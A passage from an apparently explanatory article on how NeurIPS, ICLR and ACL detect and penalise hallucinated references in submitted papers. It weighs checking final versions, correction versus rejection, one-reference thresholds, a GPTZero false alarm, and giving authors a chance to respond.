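But a check at submission cannot catch a reference that an author adds later. ACL's scan could catch these late additions because it covered the files ACL was about to publish, but by then reviewers had finished their work and authors were already planning to attend. Checking both the submitted and final versions of a paper would cost NeurIPS about $1,075 for the software. Staff would need to look only at references that had changed in the second round.

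Confidentiality also hinders early checks, because NeurIPS does not let reviewers share submissions with outside LLMs. The organisers, however, can make their own agreements with outside companies. For the position paper track, Pangram agreed not to retain any data from the submissions.

Authors can also check their references before they submit, or use better tools to find them. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Elicit and Undermind, which retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. The tools almost never produced a false reference, but some references had small errors copied from a database, and some real papers did not support the claims that cited them. The checks at NeurIPS, ICLR and ACL would not reliably catch that last problem, because they are designed to find references with badly wrong details or to works that do not exist.

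### Correct or reject?

Of the options that Jessica Hullman raised in January, ACL and ICLR chose rejection, and NeurIPS has in effect left corrections to the authors.

The case for correction is strongest when the false reference supports a background claim, as in "SHAP Meets Tensor Networks". Replacing the reference takes a few minutes and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged, while rejection delays results that may be sound. But if papers are only corrected, authors risk almost nothing by leaving their references unchecked, because at worst they have to fix one line. Rejection gives them a reason to check, although no venue has yet published evidence that it reduces the number of false references.

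A conference also has to decide how many false references warrant a penalty. ICLR rejected papers for a single confirmed case, and neither ACL nor arXiv has announced a higher minimum. Requiring two would protect authors from many isolated mistakes by the software. But 22 of the 51 papers on GPTZero's list have only one entry, so this rule might let a large share of affected papers through. It would also be more lenient toward a paper that cites one wholly invented source than toward a paper that garbles the author lists of two real ones.

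Whether a paper is rejected also depends on how the venue defines a hallucinated citation. ACL rejected papers for citing work that does not exist. ICLR also counted "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", which could include a real title with invented authors. "TokenSwap" cites a real paper but gets all but one of the authors' surnames wrong, so it might have been rejected at ICLR but not at ACL.

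### Who pays for a false alarm?

GPTZero listed only one reference in "Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification" as hallucinated, and that reference turned out to be real. A conference that made the same mistake under a strict rule would have rejected the paper for a correct reference.

GPTZero is known to have wrongly listed one paper out of 51, or about 2 percent. If ACL's experts made mistakes at the same rate, about two of their roughly 100 rejections would have been wrong. This is only an illustration, because it rests on a single known error and ACL's senior area chairs probably know their field's literature better than GPTZero's staff do. But unpublished manuscripts are hard to find, even for experts.

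The authors are usually the people best able to settle such a case. "Optimal Rates" shares two authors with the cited article, so they could probably have produced the manuscript at once. ICLR let authors do something like this on appeal, but only after rejecting their paper. ACL's statement describes no such opportunity. The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track put much more of the burden on authors. They rejected 178 papers with no appeal under normal circumstances, and asked the other 123 groups of authors for a version history showing what they had written before using AI.

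A conference could instead send authors the flagged references before deciding and give them a few days to supply a link or a copy. This would take little of the organisers' time and would clear cases like "Optimal Rates". It would be less useful for cases like "AutoSciDACT", where the authors named a real paper but the printed reference was still false. Other authors could search for a real paper on the same subject and say they had meant to cite it. The organisers would then have to decide whether to believe them, or reject the submission for the printed error regardless of intent.
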